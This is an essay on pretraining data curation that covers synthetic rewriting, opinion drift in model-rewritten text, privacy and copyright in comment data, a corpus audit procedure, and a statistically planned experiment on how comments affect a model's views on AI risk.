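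Rewritten text works better as a supplement to original text than as a replacement. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats, though not dialogue. Models trained only on pages rewritten as lists of questions and answers averaged 13.1 on 12 tests, compared with 14.5 when half the text was original. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, based on more than 1,000 trained models, found that models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from natural text, but that mixing one third rephrased text with natural text could speed up training five to ten times.

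Generated text can also be more repetitive than a comment section, where people disagree in different ways. When Niklaus and colleagues had the model Qwen 3 rewrite 10,000 pages as mathematics problems, 7,619 of the results began with the same word.

### The generating model's opinions

A model can change the opinion in a text even when instructed to preserve it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while keeping the original meaning. The models moved the posts in consistent directions, for example towards support for gun control. The size and direction of the change correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion the model expressed when asked directly.

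Models from different developers mostly introduced similar biases, so dividing the work among several of them would not cancel the bias out. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) also found that after language models rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often labelled the writers as Democrats, even when they were Republicans.

Invented debates are riskier because there is no original text to check them against. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had models debate four political issues as Republicans and Democrats. Both sides drifted towards the view that the model expressed without an assigned role. The simulated Republicans became more moderate even when they talked only to each other, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

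These models date from 2023, and newer ones may keep to a role better. None of the studies tested arguments about AI risk, but a generated debate on that subject would probably end closer to agreement than a real one, and a model trained on many such debates could underestimate how much people disagree. Generated debates can teach a model how an argument works, but they aren't evidence of what people think.

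### Privacy, copyright and abuse

Restoring more of a discussion also restores more of what its participants might not want copied. Replacing usernames with tags hides only the most obvious identifiers. If someone deletes a post, a reply may still quote it. Transcribing screenshots can turn a private message into searchable text with names in it. Oh and colleagues released their descriptions without filtering out personal information and left that filtering to whoever trains on them.

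A site's subject affects who its users expect to read their posts. People arguing about AI policy on a public forum usually hope that strangers will read them, but people on a forum for patients may have very different expectations even if their posts are just as public. A developer could therefore include discussions site by site, starting with sites whose operators and users have agreed. Removing deleted posts before each release would also help, although it can't change a model already trained on them.

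Commenters usually keep their copyright, as on Reddit, so a developer who has a site's permission to crawl may still need the commenters' permission to republish their comments. This may be true even if a model paraphrases them. One compromise is to publish page addresses and extraction code instead of the text. People who run the code later won't collect comments that have since been deleted, but experiments become harder to repeat as pages disappear.

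Abuse is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A developer can filter each comment separately instead of discarding a whole page over one insult. Leaving a marker where a comment was removed shows readers that a reply has lost its target. The filter should have access to the parent comment so that it doesn't misclassify counter speech as abuse.

### How to audit a pipeline

A small audit can show which of these measures a corpus needs. For a disputed topic such as AI risk, it could work as follows:

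1. Draw pages from the raw crawl, before extraction or filtering, by searching the HTML for terms related to the topic. Take at least 100 pages of each type, such as news articles, blogs and forum threads.
2. Open each page in a browser soon after the crawl, expand the hidden comments and save a full picture of it. This also reveals comments that the crawler missed.
3. Have two people mark every image, caption, comment and rebuttal. They should sort images into decoration, photographs, charts, diagrams and screenshots. A rebuttal is a reply that gives a reason against a specific claim.
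4. Find the stage at which each item disappeared: the crawl, extraction, filtering or deduplication.
5. For each surviving rebuttal, check whether a reader of the text alone can tell which claim it answers.
6. Record whether each article and comment expresses more or less concern about the risk, to show whether the losses favour one side.

Curators should report the results by page type, with the page as the unit. Comments on the same page usually survive or disappear together, so 4,000 comments from 100 pages provide much less evidence than 4,000 separate pages would. With 100 pages of one type, the margin of error for the share that lost a rebuttal would be up to about 10 percentage points.

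Pooled totals can mislead as well. If one page keeps both of its rebuttals and another loses all 98 of its own, the pooled loss is 98%, but the average loss per page is 50%. Both figures are useful, the first for measuring how much text was lost overall and the second for describing a typical page.

### The missing experiment

An audit measures what was lost but not how the loss affects a model. To measure that effect, researchers could make four versions of the same pages about AI risk: one with comments, one with image descriptions, one with both and one with neither. All four would have the same articles, captions and alt text. The table gives one possible design, with amounts in billions of tokens.

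| Version | Articles | Comments | Image descriptions | General web text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Comments only | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Descriptions only | 1.0 | – | 0.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Neither | 1.0 | – | – | 9.0 | 10.0 |

General text on other subjects makes the totals equal. Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch, but a first test could start from an existing model and add only these 10 billion tokens. The versions with comments contain more text about AI risk, which could itself change the model. A fifth version, with the same comments as separate documents, would test whether placing them under the article matters.

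The tests should cover two things. The first is the model's stated position, such as its estimate of the risk or its agreement with particular claims. Each question needs several wordings, because wording can affect the answers. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that models sometimes changed a political judgement when a statement was reworded without changing its meaning. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Grok 4.3's average lean on one set of questions about AI was −0.12 with prompts built from templates and 0.02 with prompts written by a language model.

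The second is knowledge of counterarguments. Researchers could give the model a claim from one of the articles and ask for the strongest objection. Graders who don't know which version produced the answer would compare it with the rebuttals recorded in the audit. Some questions should cover objections that appear only in comments, and others objections that also appear in articles. If comments matter as expected, the versions should differ more on the first group. A few questions should ask about facts that appear only in images.

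A model could improve on the second test without changing on the first, which would be a good result for a developer who wants it to know the arguments without pushing it towards a conclusion. The researchers should run both tests before and after identical chat training, because chat training removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

### How many questions and runs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a change from 45% to 50% in how often a model chooses the more worried answer. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If each version answers its own independent questions, the number needed per version is

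(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

or about 1,600. Rewording a question does not create a new one. If *m* wordings of a question have answers with a correlation of *r*, they provide as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent questions. With four wordings and a correlation of 0.6, 400 questions give 1,600 answers but are worth only about 570 questions. *evalci* (2026) notes that standard errors that account for repeated answers can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings.

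Using the same questions for every version reduces the number needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison. If two versions give different answers to a share *d* of the questions, the formula becomes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − 0.05²) / 0.05²

which gives about 620 questions when *d* is 20%. The researchers won't know *d* in advance, so 1,600 is a safer target.

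No number of questions removes the variation between training runs. Li and colleagues' repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 1.0 point, and Niklaus and colleagues found 0.16 to 0.49 in a larger set. Both figures are for averages over many tasks, and a test of opinions may vary more. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points. Comparing the two versions with comments to the two without them, the standard error from training alone is

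2 / √(runs per version)

To detect a five-point change with 80% power, the total standard error must be no more than 5 / 2.8, or about 1.8 points. With one run per version, training alone contributes 2 points, so the total would be too high even with a million questions. With four runs per version, training contributes 1 point, which leaves room for the error from the questions. Testing whether comments matter more when image descriptions are present would take about four times as many runs.

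Training each version four times means training 16 models. For models with seven billion parameters, this would take roughly 4,700 GPU-hours, assuming six operations per parameter per token and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 GPU-hours to generate their rewritten corpus, so a group with enough compute to produce a corpus like theirs could also run this experiment.

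Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to add a version whose comments all take one side, which should clearly change the model's answers. If it doesn't, the tests are too weak to detect the effect. The second is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as unimportant, so that failing to find an effect isn't automatically taken as evidence that there is none.

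In this design, comments make up 10% of the training text, far more than comments about AI risk do in an ordinary corpus. If they make no difference at that level, they are unlikely to matter at their natural share. If they do make a difference, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with smaller shares to find where the effect disappears.
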